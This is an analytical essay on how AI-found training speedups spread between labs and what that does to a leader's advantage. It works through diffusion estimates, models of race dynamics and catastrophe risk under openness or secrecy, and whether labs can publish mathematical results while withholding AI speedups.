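The more capable labs there are, the sooner one of them is likely to repeat a discovery. Suppose each follower has a 5% chance per month of finding a certain speedup. The chance that a single follower finds it within six months is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. With five followers, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. This assumes that the labs' chances are independent, but labs may use similar AI agents that tend to find and miss the same things. In Prime Intellect's tests of 18 models, most came up with similar ideas for improving an optimizer.

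### How long GPT-3 took to spread

There is little data on how fast AI-found speedups spread, but Cottier measured how long other organizations took to catch up with GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. Meta's OPT-175B, which came after 23 months, was the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3.

The main obstacle was computing power, followed by a lack of experienced staff. Algorithms were less of an obstacle, because most of the important ideas were public. DeepMind and Google already had the computers and the people, and Cottier thinks they were slow mainly because they had not realized how useful a model like GPT-3 would be. He estimates that without OpenAI's papers, no one else would have discovered GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind them for another six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

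Cottier also estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 but $1.7 million for OPT-175B, a sevenfold drop. Nvidia's A100 chips, which Meta used, can be up to six times as efficient as the V100s OpenAI had used, so better chips could explain most of the difference. Meta also benefited from public research and open-source software for training large models. Cottier calls this process a diffusion cascade, in which the spread of tools and data helps others reproduce a model its developer has kept private.

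A speedup may spread much faster than a whole model like GPT-3 did. A competitor can install a new kernel in minutes, while OPT-175B, a replication of GPT-3, took a core team of 11 people and millions of dollars' worth of computing. GPT-3 is a better comparison for large changes in training methods, which a lab has to test at great expense before relying on them.

### Compute, shared progress and company technique

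To separate shared progress from company technique, Mertens and colleagues used scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, corrected for guessing. If y is a model's score as a fraction, their equation is

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + company effect + model effect.

The left-hand side is called the log-odds, and it rises by 0.789 when compute rises tenfold. The period effect covers improvements that all developers share, the company effect covers a developer's lasting advantage over small developers, and the model effect covers the rest.

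Dividing an effect by 0.789 converts it into powers of ten of compute. The period effect is 0.692 higher for models from mid-2024 to early 2025 than for those from late 2022 to mid-2023. This difference gives the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress, since 10^(0.692/0.789) is about 7.5.

At the frontier, compute mattered far more than technique. The best score in the data rose from 30.2% (Llama 2 70B) to 84.6% (GPT-4.5). Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between those two models, or by 3.7 powers of ten, which adds 3.7 × 0.789 = 2.9 to the log-odds.

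| Cause | Change in log-odds from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Company technique | +0.3 |
| Other features of the models | −1.3 |
| Total (differs from the sum because of rounding) | +2.5 |

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They conclude that a company or country probably can't stay ahead without better access to compute.

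Company technique mattered more for smaller models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15% fell about 50-fold, and shared progress and company technique contributed about equally. The 50-fold estimate may be too high. Nvidia made the most efficient of these models, Minitron 4B, by shrinking a larger one, and the estimate appears to leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

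After accounting for release date, the researchers also found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles of models from the same company. This difference partly reflects specialization, fine-tuning and errors in the data, including rough estimates of the compute used for closed models. How much companies could gain just by using their own best methods everywhere depends on how much of the difference comes from better methods.

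The estimates for individual companies are uncertain too. OpenAI's company effect corresponds to using compute about ten times as efficiently as small developers, but its standard error is almost as large as the effect, so the data can't rule out that OpenAI had no advantage. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are similarly uncertain.

The study provides little evidence of how quickly a technique spreads because it divides the data into three periods of nine to twelve months. A method that one company invented and others copied within six months could look like shared progress from the start. The estimated period effect also barely changed between the second and third periods (0.702 and 0.692), although researchers were still publishing new methods.

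The study also cannot measure the effect of AI-found speedups. Its data end in March 2025, two months before Google announced AlphaEvolve, and exclude reasoning models. Even with newer data, the method would miss most gains from faster kernels and chips. Mertens and colleagues calculate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, which counts operations rather than the time or money they take. If a faster kernel lets a lab train on 10% more text in the same time, the calculated compute rises by 10%, as if the lab had bought more chips.

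## What a shared speedup does to a leader's advantage

When a speedup spreads, the leader and its followers can all do more with their existing chips. How this affects the leader's advantage depends on how that advantage is measured. The ratio between two labs' effective compute can stay the same while the absolute difference grows, and neither directly measures what their models can do.

### The access effect and the performance effect

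Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys more performance, so someone with $1,000 in 2021 could train a better classifier.

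Pilz and colleagues then imagine a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. A capability appears once a model's performance passes a threshold, which at first nobody can reach. As efficiency improves, the large investor crosses the threshold first, then the company, then the individual. By that time the large investor is far past the threshold and may have found other capabilities. Every improvement that helps a follower reach the leader's old level also raises the leader's level, so the leader keeps reaching new capabilities first.

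This basic model assumes that spending stays constant, that everyone gets every improvement and that nobody can use anyone else's AI models. In practice, the largest investors have raised their spending fastest, which widens their lead. They have also become more secretive. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. But a leader that sells access to its AI model or releases the parameters gives others capabilities they could not have trained themselves.

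### A tenfold lead in numbers

Suppose a leader has 10 units of effective compute and a follower has 1. A speedup that doubles both gives them 20 and 2. The ratio is still 10, but the difference has grown from 9 units to 18.

The effect can also be expressed in time. If a lab's compute triples every year, it grows by a factor of 3ᵗ in t years. A speedup of m is worth the time that growth would take to provide the same increase, so 3ᵗ = m and

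t = ln(m)/ln(3) years.

A 1% speedup, about the size of AlphaEvolve's saving on Gemini's training, is worth about 3 days. A doubling is worth about 7.6 months.

The same formula gives the follower's lag, the time it needs to reach the leader's current effective compute. A tenfold gap means a lag of ln(10)/ln(3) years, or about 25 months.

| Who gets the doubling | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Difference | Follower's lag |
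|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 25 months |
| Both | 20 | 2 | 10 | 18 | 25 months |
| Only the leader | 20 | 1 | 20 | 19 | 33 months |
| Only the follower | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 18 months |

If the leader already uses the speedup in secret, publishing it cuts the follower's lag from 33 months to 25. If both labs start using it at the same time, the lag does not change, but the follower reaches any given level 7.6 months sooner. For example, it reaches 10 units after about 18 months instead of 25.

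If the leader briefly delays publication, the follower loses only the extra work it could have done during the delay. Suppose the leader keeps the doubling to itself for six months and then publishes it. The follower still reaches 10 units after about 18 months, because by then it has had the speedup for a year. The lost work can matter a great deal, however, if it would have produced further speedups.

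Tripling is a round figure between two of Epoch AI's estimates. The first is that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a doubling would equal 5.2 months of growth. The second is that the new computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a doubling would equal 9.1 months of growth.

Followers also benefit from other advances in algorithms. If these cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, a lab that triples its physical compute in a year has 30 times as much effective compute at the end of it. A tenfold gap then takes about eight months to close, and a twofold gap takes 2.4 months. These times are closer to what has happened with real models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that cheaper open-weight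 models have often matched expensive proprietary ones in less than a year.

### Gains that grow with scale

A shared method can favour the leader if it works better with more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a team mostly from MIT tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scales, the team's experiments and figures from other studies could explain less than a 100-fold gain.

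The team then extrapolated to the compute of a large 2023 training run and got a total gain of 3,360-fold. This is the product of three parts:

- 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with the transformer
- 3.7-fold from a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training data
- 2.6-fold from all the other changes the team counted

The gains from the first two depend on how much compute a lab uses, and they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. A lab with little compute would have seen much slower progress. At 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over the whole period might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give in ten years. The largest figures are uncertain because the team's own models had at most 29 million parameters.

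Suppose the leader has 10 units of compute and the follower has 1, as in the earlier example, and a published method doubles the follower's effective compute. If the method's multiplier doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, the leader's effective compute quadruples, giving the leader 40 units and the follower 2. The ratio rises from 10 to 20, just as it would if the leader had kept secret a method that doubles effective compute at any scale.

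The follower's lag, however, stays at 25 months, because the follower gets the full fourfold benefit once it has as many chips as the leader has today. A shared method of this kind widens the gap in effective compute at any given moment, but it doesn't lengthen the leader's head start.

### Diminishing returns to compute

More compute improves a model by less and less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a standard formula for a language model's loss:

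L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is training compute. The 1.7 is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. If the removable part of the follower's loss is 1, a leader with ten times the compute has 10^(−0.155), or 0.70. The gap is 0.30. A shared doubling multiplies both numbers by 0.90, which shrinks the gap to 0.27. If the leader keeps the doubling private, the gap grows to 0.37.

Gundlach and colleagues apply the formula to a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 on training and a frontier developer that starts with the same budget but raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year. For both, hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold. With these numbers, the difference in their losses grows for about 3.3 years, then shrinks because both losses are approaching the same limit.

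This result depends heavily on sharing. If the meek developer got the hardware improvements but none of the algorithmic ones, the same calculation would put the peak at 5.8 years and make it 2.7 times as high. The gap would still close, but much more slowly.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best overall score on MMLU-Pro with the best score among cheap models, which cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, and found that the two converged quickly. When they grouped models by number of parameters instead, the gap seemed to stay the same or widen, though they call those data inconclusive.

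They also point out that a small difference in loss can hide a large difference in ability. For instance, only a few tokens in a large body of text involve elementary arithmetic, but predicting them correctly requires knowing its rules. And the argument assumes that models learn from a fixed body of human text, which may not hold for models that learn by trial and error or from AI-generated data.

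### When arriving second is enough

Fogelson and colleagues, including all three researchers who wrote the meek-models paper, show that its conclusion depends on what one measures. If a measure has an upper limit, such as 100% on a test, the gap between a frontier developer and a meek one always disappears eventually. If it has no limit, the gap disappears only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, which is extremely slow.

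A shared speedup can therefore narrow a leader's advantage in error rate while widening its advantage in the length of task it can finish. Suppose a model fails at each step of a task with probability ε, independently of the other steps. The longest task it can finish half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. If the follower's error rate per step is 1% and falls with compute in the same way as the loss, a leader with ten times the compute has an error rate of 0.7%. Halving both error rates takes about 90 times as much effective compute. The gap in error rate then falls from 0.3 to 0.15 percentage points, while the gap in task length grows from about 30 steps to 60.

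| | Follower's error rate | Leader's error rate | Follower's longest task | Leader's longest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1% | 0.70% | 69 steps | 99 steps |
| After 90 times more effective compute for both | 0.5% | 0.35% | 138 steps | 198 steps |

The difference in error rates falls by half, while the difference in task length doubles from 30 steps to 60. Customers who want short tasks done reliably will care less and less about which lab's model they use, but those who want to hand over the longest possible tasks will still prefer the leader's model.

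For other purposes, a model only has to be good enough. A budget smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so someone who only wants to beat human players gains nothing from a stronger program. Fogelson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to some dangerous capabilities, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. Much of the harm becomes possible once a model can do this, even if the leader's model could do it long before.

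A shared speedup shortens the time between the two labs' arrivals only if the leader has already reached the threshold. If the threshold is at 10 units, the leader is there today, and a shared doubling brings the follower's arrival forward from 25 months to 18, leaving society seven months less to prepare defences. If the threshold is at 30 units, the doubling brings the leader's arrival forward from 12 months to about four. The follower still arrives 25 months after the leader, because both dates move 7.6 months earlier.

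In a contest with a single winner, coming second may be worth nothing. A government may give a contract to the developer of whichever model scores highest, however small the difference. Pilz and colleagues cite algorithmic trading, where a tiny advantage in speed can bring large profits. A leader in such a market loses little from a shared speedup as long as it stays ahead.

### Can efficiency make up for a lack of compute?

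Efficiency gains reduce a follower's lag only if the follower gains more than the leader does. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether this is realistic for labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Such a lab could try to invent better methods than the leaders do. A shortage of chips gives it a strong reason to be efficient, and a failed experiment costs less when training runs are small. But leaders can afford more experiments and higher salaries, and some methods show their value only at large scale. Epoch AI thinks leaders are more likely to innovate faster.

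Copying an advance is easier than discovering it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs followed within months, some with several times less training compute. But leaders can copy followers too, especially when the followers publish their models. A lab that copies a training method also has to do its own training run, which may take three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime.

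The most promising route is distillation, which means training on the outputs of a leader's model. This favours followers because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold. If it made the follower in the example five times as efficient and didn't help the leader, the follower would have 5 units to the leader's 10, and the lag would fall from 25 months to 7.6.

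Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, works less well for small models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. A model with 32 billion parameters distilled from it scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Leaders can also limit distillation by keeping their best models from the public. Epoch AI concludes that labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't catch up through efficiency.

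Once someone publishes an AI-discovered kernel or multiplication scheme, leaders can use it as easily as followers can, and often more easily, because leaders have more engineers to adapt it. It helps a follower catch up only if the leader already had an equivalent.

### Speedups that lead to more speedups

A speedup raises a lab's effective compute once, but the lab can use the extra compute to look for further speedups. Google, for example, used AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini, to train Gemini faster. Epoch AI notes that leaders can run more copies of the best models to do AI research. As of April 2026 it considered the benefit "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years. Leaders could then extend their lead in capabilities without widening their lead in compute.

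*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) builds this feedback into an economic model. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that AI research becomes ten times as fast over this period for the same compute, because better AI helps with the research. He also assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles research speed at a given level of capability.

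With these assumptions and steady growth in compute, the whole period takes 18 months, about 15 for the first half of the progress and three for the second. If one lab had twice as much effective compute for research throughout, it would finish in 14.4 months by Gan's formula. Its lead would be only 3.6 months, but the other labs would be less than halfway through when it finished, because progress is so fast at the end.

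These numbers are assumptions, and weaker feedback would give less dramatic results. But they illustrate why a short period of secrecy may matter more than in the simple example. When compute grows at a fixed rate, a follower that gets a speedup six months late catches up almost completely. But if each speedup also makes research faster, the leader may have found the next one by then.

### Bostrom on openness

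In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that publishing algorithms and code would lead to a closer race to build the first superintelligent AI. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them can work near the frontier. Bostrom wrote this before labs had AI systems that could find their own speedups.

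In a closer race, a developer is more likely to lose its lead by being cautious. Bostrom imagines that making an advanced AI safe takes six months of extra work after the rest of it is finished. A developer with a long lead can do this work and still be first, but in a close race a less careful competitor would overtake it. The same applies if a safe version runs much more slowly than an unsafe one. Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

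This argument matters more when competitors have similar amounts of compute. In the example, publishing the private doubling cuts the leader's advantage from 33 months to 25, which still leaves plenty of time for a six-month pause. But if two labs have equal compute, a private doubling gives one of them a 7.6-month lead, and publishing it reduces that lead to zero. Some real competitors are close to equal. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% more compute than Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, which amounts to a lead of about one month if compute triples every year.

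Bostrom also gives reasons for openness. It makes a small group less likely to monopolize the benefits of advanced AI, and outside experts may notice dangers that a developer has overlooked. If developers expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race, they have less reason to put speed before safety. Information that a lab releases years before the final stage would probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness may do little to narrow the gap between competitors. But a lab that plans to become secretive later cannot credibly promise to share.

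### A model in which publication ends the race

Gan's model leads to a different conclusion. In it, three identical labs each decide how much of their compute to spend on making their AI models more capable. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research, which raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three. The labs also compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win it.

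Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the total risk before a lab will accept it. If a common rule slows every lab equally, the only cost is that profits arrive later, so the threshold is the monthly discount rate r, which he sets at 0.25%. For N labs that race, it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value and κ measures how much an earlier finish improves a lab's odds. With N = 3, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075, the threshold is about 8.3%, or 33 times as high.

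Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of this 8.3%. Another 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only its own third of the risk its research adds. The rest is the ordinary loss from waiting.

Gan then supposes that every lab immediately publishes all its findings about capabilities, so they all build on the same frontier and finish at the same time. A lab that works faster speeds up its competitors just as much, so it can't improve its chance of winning. Its research also raises the risk from every lab's models, so it has to take all of that added risk into account. Both reasons to race disappear, and the threshold falls to 0.25%.

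| | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs don't compete for a prize, but keep their findings private | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule, or full and immediate publication | 69 months | 6% |

These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also reports a version that starts from 25%, in which a common rule reduces the risk to about 4%. In the main version, labs under a common rule spend only 0.06% of their compute on improving capabilities. Real labs are unlikely to slow down that much, partly because they need better models to attract customers, and Gan's model leaves out their income from customers during this period.

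### Why the two arguments differ

Bostrom assumes that labs still build their own systems after sharing algorithms, and that one of them can still finish first, while Gan assumes in his model that publication makes all the labs finish together.

Even if the leader and the follower in the example published every algorithm they had, the leader would still have ten times the compute and a lead of 25 months. They would finish together only if they also shared their trained models, or if they had equal compute and needed the same time to put each finding to use. Gan's result therefore applies to much fuller openness than publishing kernels or multiplication schemes.

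Gan names three ways in which real publication falls short of his ideal:

- Labs publish late, which gives them a head start. With his numbers, a three-month delay multiplies a lab's odds against each competitor by about 1.25.
- They keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again.
- Foreign competitors can read what they publish, and the model leaves these competitors out.

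The length of the head start also matters in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models labs that can hide new capabilities until they release a product. A longer delay before release lets a lab build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes it harder for the labs to keep to an understanding that they will go slowly.

Partial publication could even make the race worse in Gan's own model, because the access effect may let another lab compete at the frontier while the prize remains. With a prize three times the value of each lab's other business, the threshold for accepting a month's delay is 5.0% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. This resembles Bostrom's concern about a larger pool of competitors.

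Gan also assumes that all labs agree about the danger and want equally to avoid it, while Bostrom expects that a large group will include someone willing to take the risk. If one lab in Gan's model thought the danger was negligible, it would keep pushing the shared frontier forward even under full publication, and the other labs would move with it.

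## Whether a leader can publish general science and hold back AI speedups

A leading lab could try to share its scientific results without helping its competitors build AI. It would immediately publish what its AI finds in mathematics, medicine and materials research, but keep secret anything that makes AI cheaper to train or run. This would work only if the lab can tell the two kinds of result apart before it publishes, and if its secrets last long enough to matter.

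Three questions help to sort any particular find:

- Can anyone use it on AI chips now?
- Does it reveal a method that others could reuse to find speedups of their own?
- Would others soon find it anyway?

A leading lab can publish a result without helping the labs behind it if nobody can use the result on a chip and it teaches no reusable method. Keeping any other result secret helps the leader only until someone else finds the same thing.

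### Who gains from a publication

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) studied a related question, whether publishing AI research does more to help people who want to misuse it or people who want to prevent misuse. A publication makes a difference to people who can apply it and would not have obtained the knowledge otherwise. People with few skills can't apply it, and the most skilled would have discovered it themselves, so those in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", gain the most.

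A rough formula captures the idea. The chance that publication makes a difference to a lab is the chance that it can apply the find, times the chance that it would not have made the find itself. With invented figures for a new training method:

| Who reads the paper | Can apply it | Would find it within a year | Publication makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group | 10% | 1% | 10% |
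| Follower with a tenth of the leader's compute | 80% | 30% | 56% |
| Close competitor | 95% | 80% | 19% |

Which readers gain from a publication depends on the type of knowledge. Even very capable readers gain from a discovery that only a handful of scientists could have made, because they would not have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the Einstein case. If a discovery takes almost no skill to apply, less capable readers gain too. A finished kernel for a common Nvidia chip is close to this.

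Different parts of one publication also help different readers. The scientific insight matters most to strong teams that had nearly reached it. Code matters most to weaker teams, since strong ones can rebuild it from the paper. Trained parameters matter most to people who can't afford the training. A lab that publishes a paper but withholds the code therefore hinders universities and small companies more than it hinders its closest competitors.

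Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common argument for publishing that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasoned this way, everyone would publish. They advise researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. They do consider the chance that the people they worry about would make the discovery on their own. For AI speedups, this is the chance that followers would find the speedup in their own labs. A leader that cares only about its own lead would also consider the chance that a third lab publishes the speedup, because it would then no longer be secret.

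### Four cases

The proof that the matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4 is easy to classify as general science. The algorithms that others have built on it are galactic, meaning they are faster only for matrices too large to use in practice. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026), notes that the result will not directly make existing GPUs faster. The proof contains new methods, but no one has turned them into a speedup.

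It is harder to say how soon another lab would have found it, but a related result gives a hint. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, and OpenAI released its own later that day. The conjecture holds that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix, a quantity similar to the determinant, grows faster than any fixed power of n. According to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), Anthropic proved a minimum that grows as e raised to a multiple of (log n)^(4/3), while OpenAI's version has 5/4 in place of 4/3. The different bounds suggest that the labs worked separately. But OpenAI may have timed its release to answer Anthropic's, and an obscure find would probably take longer to repeat because labs try famous problems first.

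AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme is closer to practical use, but its extra additions have so far kept it from speeding up AI training. Kaporin had already found a different 48-multiplication scheme, but outside researchers needed AlphaEvolve's to derive the real-number version. Keeping AlphaEvolve's scheme secret would have deprived mathematicians of a useful starting point without protecting any known computing advantage.

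AlphaEvolve's white paper only partly separated science from speedups. Google DeepMind printed the multiplication schemes and the scheduling function in full, but described the tiling rule for Gemini's kernel and the edits to attention code without giving the code. The choice of what to print looks careful, since the scheduling function suits Google's own mix of jobs. Google had also been running that function privately in its data centres for more than a year when it announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. But the white paper also explained the search loop, which can find further speedups and was probably worth more to competitors than any single find in the paper. Sharma's open copy appeared six days later.

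The chip-manufacturing company Substrate used AlphaEvolve on computational lithography, which is neither pure science nor AI development. Factories print circuits by projecting a pattern onto silicon, but the features are so small that the pattern blurs. Engineers use computational lithography simulations to work out how to correct for the blurring. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve made Substrate's software several times as fast, which lets the company run much larger simulations.

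No AI model runs faster as a result. If the lithography simulations eventually lead to cheaper or better chips, AI labs will benefit along with everyone else who buys them, but only after years of work in factories. In 2023, Nvidia announced cuLitho, its own library for speeding up these calculations, so secrecy would not have kept faster lithography software from the industry. Google also may not be free to publish improvements to a customer's code.

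| Find | Usable on AI chips now | Reusable method | Others would find it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that ω = 9/4 | No | In mathematics, but not yet for AI | Possibly soon |
| 48-multiplication scheme | In principle, with no known gain | Helps searches for other schemes | Partly, as Kaporin's scheme shows |
| AlphaEvolve white paper | Some finds, mostly at Google | Yes, the search loop | Probably, but later |
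| Faster lithography software | No | Perhaps for other chipmakers | Yes, similar tools existed |

### What OpenAI published

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, covered fields from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography. An internal version of Astra, then its next major model, found the solutions using about $2,000 of tokens. OpenAI soon had many more results and asked some mathematicians about setting up an advisory board. The mathematicians decided to form an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its members, who include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, take no payment for the work.

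AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that labs release significant results as soon as possible, in a repository that no AI lab controls, and pay for the work of understanding them. AGMAI also asks labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use, warning that this could create "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field".

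A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts containing 372 families of results. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. By 25 November the repository held 730 manuscripts in 375 families, and about 42% of the main results had formal proofs, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data rather than finished papers.

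OpenAI followed some of AGMAI's advice. It published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used and statistics on the problems attempted, and it promised to fund workshops and conferences. But it put the papers in its own GitHub repository and did not agree to stop testing unreleased models. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* defends this testing as a way to develop better tools for scientists sooner. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release and said mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson replied that the association does not speak for the whole field, though he too wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better.

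OpenAI's release combined general science with computing results, including a new algorithm for the Fourier transform and proofs that faster matrix multiplication is possible in theory. OpenAI published one of these proofs 12 days after the date on its manuscript. It withheld the model that had found the proofs, and said it was working to release that model responsibly.

OpenAI's announcement contains no rule for withholding results and does not mention AI speedups. If each family answers one problem, the model produced publishable results for about 9% of the problems it received. An outsider can't tell from these totals alone whether OpenAI withheld any other solutions.

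The closest thing to a stated limit is about cryptography, not AI speedups. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography. This limits what researchers look for, so there is less to keep secret. A lab is unlikely to apply the same rule to AI speedups, because it wants to use them itself.

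### What Google publishes, and why labs publish at all

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months and had made its approval process stricter. Despite these limits, the company published the AlphaEvolve white paper, which describes a powerful method, the following month.

In its May 2026 update on AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind reported that the system had cut a measure of unnecessary writing to storage by 20% in Spanner, Google's database. In two days it had also found better rules for what to keep in a cache, a task that used to take months. The update includes no code for either improvement, or for the circuit that Google built into its next TPU. Three months later, Dupont and colleagues explained in full how they had lowered the bound on the matrix multiplication exponent. This difference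 fits a policy of publishing mathematics and holding back speedups, but it is weak evidence of one because a short update would leave out code anyway.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons for companies to publish even when competitors read their papers, including a better reputation with investors and potential employees, marketing, and preventing competitors from patenting the same idea. But a company can make more money from a technology if competitors learn less about it. Publishing a famous theorem brings most of the reputation and gives away little that competitors can use, so labs have a commercial reason to publish general science and hold back AI speedups. AGMAI, however, urges labs not to use mathematics to promote their models.

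Labs may also keep the AI systems that make the discoveries to themselves. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organizations in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Twelve mentioned competitive advantage as a reason, and ten mentioned limited compute, since a chip that serves customers can't do research at the same time. Ten saw labs' need for revenue and investment as a reason to release such systems. The interviewers invited 182 people, so those who agreed may not be typical.

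### The case that separation works

The speedups that save a leading lab the most computing tend to have little scientific value. Google's tiling rule applies to one kernel on Google's chips, and mathematicians and doctors lose nothing if the company keeps it secret. The exponent proof matters a lot to mathematicians but saves no lab any time. A lab could withhold its kernels, compiler edits, circuit designs and training settings and still publish almost everything that scientists in other fields want.

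Researchers can also check many scientific results without knowing how they were found. Anyone can check AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres by calculating the distances between their centres. Chemists can make a new material and measure its properties, and biologists can test a molecule. In such cases a lab can publish what its AI found and keep the search program secret.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a March 2025 discussion of industrial espionage that some algorithmic secrets are worth $100 million but are only a few lines of code. A lab can easily leave a few lines out of a paper about medicine, but an employee can also memorize them, and a spy needs to steal very little.

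### The case that it fails

AI relies on general mathematics, and a mathematical result can become useful for AI long after its publication. The formula in the optimizer Muon adapts the Newton–Schulz iteration, which builds on a method for inverting matrices that Günther Schulz published in 1933. No reviewer at the time could have foreseen its use in training language models. Likewise, the fast Fourier transform was decades old when FlashFFTConv used it to speed up models for long sequences.

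This makes present use on AI chips a poor guide to future use. Aaronson, for example, expects some of the ideas in OpenAI's October results to become useful. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reports that the release alarmed some of the world's leading cryptographers because of where further advances in mathematics could lead.

Scientists now use AI in their work too. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve improved DeepConsensus, a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, reducing errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. AlphaEvolve also helped a neural network that plans the flow of electricity find a workable solution in more than 88% of cases, up from 14%. Schrödinger's atomic-force models, which became four times faster, are also machine-learning models. If researchers publish how they achieved gains like these, others may be able to use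 the same methods on language models. Google DeepMind has not said what AlphaEvolve changed, so it is unclear whether these gains would carry over.

Competitors can learn what is possible from a result even when the method is withheld. A follower that learns of a 23% faster kernel knows similar kernels may have room for improvement. Tests by Gideoni and colleagues suggest that knowing where to look can help more than a better search program.

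The number of results is another difficulty. AGMAI points out that AI can produce arguments that the person who prompted it can neither understand nor verify. If nobody at a lab understands a proof, nobody there can reliably judge its uses. The lab could ask another AI model to screen the papers, but if useful finds are rare, most of the papers it flags could be false alarms. Suppose that one in a hundred of OpenAI's 372 families contained an AI speedup, and that a screen missed 10% of these and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. The lab would hold back about 40 families to catch three or four speedups.

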